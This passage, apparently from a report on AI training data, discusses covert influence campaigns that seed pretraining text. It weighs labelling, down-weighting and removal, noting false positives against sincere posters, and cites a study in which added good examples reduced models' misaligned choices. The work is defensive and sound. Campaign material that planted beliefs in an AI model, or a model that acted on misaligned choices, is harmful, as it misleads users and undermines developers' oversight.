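The most common false alarms would probably come from people who share a worry or a hope. Thousands of residents may complain that a data centre has raised their electricity bills, and thousands of patients may hope that AI will find a cure. People in each group often cite the same news story, so their posts may contain the same figures. If a covert campaign also uses accurate information, fact-checking won't distinguish its posts from theirs.

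Some people who take part in a campaign sincerely believe what they post, as in the "cyborg propaganda" that Kunst and colleagues describe. Readers don't know that the posts are centrally directed, and an individual post may show no sign of it. Even careful human reviewers might disagree about how to label such a post.

### Labelling, down-weighting or removing

A developer can label a suspicious document, include it less often in training, or remove it. The right choice depends on how strong the evidence is and what the developer wants to prevent.

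Of the ways to handle suspected campaign material, labeling does the least damage when the identification is wrong. A developer can store the label separately and use it to test whether models trained with and without the documents behave differently, or put the label into the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier project, SafeLM, that marked harmful content with a special token to help steer what the model produced. A similar token could mark material from a known campaign, although SafeLM did not label coordination.

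Down-weighting suits repeated content. If 40 sites carry the same text, the developer can train on it once without judging who wrote it or why. For reworded versions, the developer could limit how many passages it takes from a single cluster. This limit would also reduce the influence of sincere opinions that many people share, so it should apply to every subject, not only to criticism of AI.

Removing documents requires the strongest evidence. If the developer in the worked example deleted everything its first search flagged, it would lose about 56 documents from outside the campaign for every one from the campaign. The lost documents would make up only 0.5% of its text about AI, but most would be by people who hold one view, and the model might learn that hardly anyone holds it.

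Adding good examples may be more effective than removing text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it reduced misaligned choices far more than removing AI text did, and it worked without any filtering. They suggest that the best approach may sometimes combine good examples, added context for negative material and selective removal. Their examples concerned AI behaviour, so a developer worried about a false claim about data centres would need to test whether accurate articles on that subject had a similar effect.

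AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they would be deciding which criticism of their own industry a model trains on. A company could reduce suspicion by applying the same rules to covert campaigns that favour the industry, such as the paid promotion of articles attacking "AI doomers". It could also let outsiders inspect a sample of what it removed.
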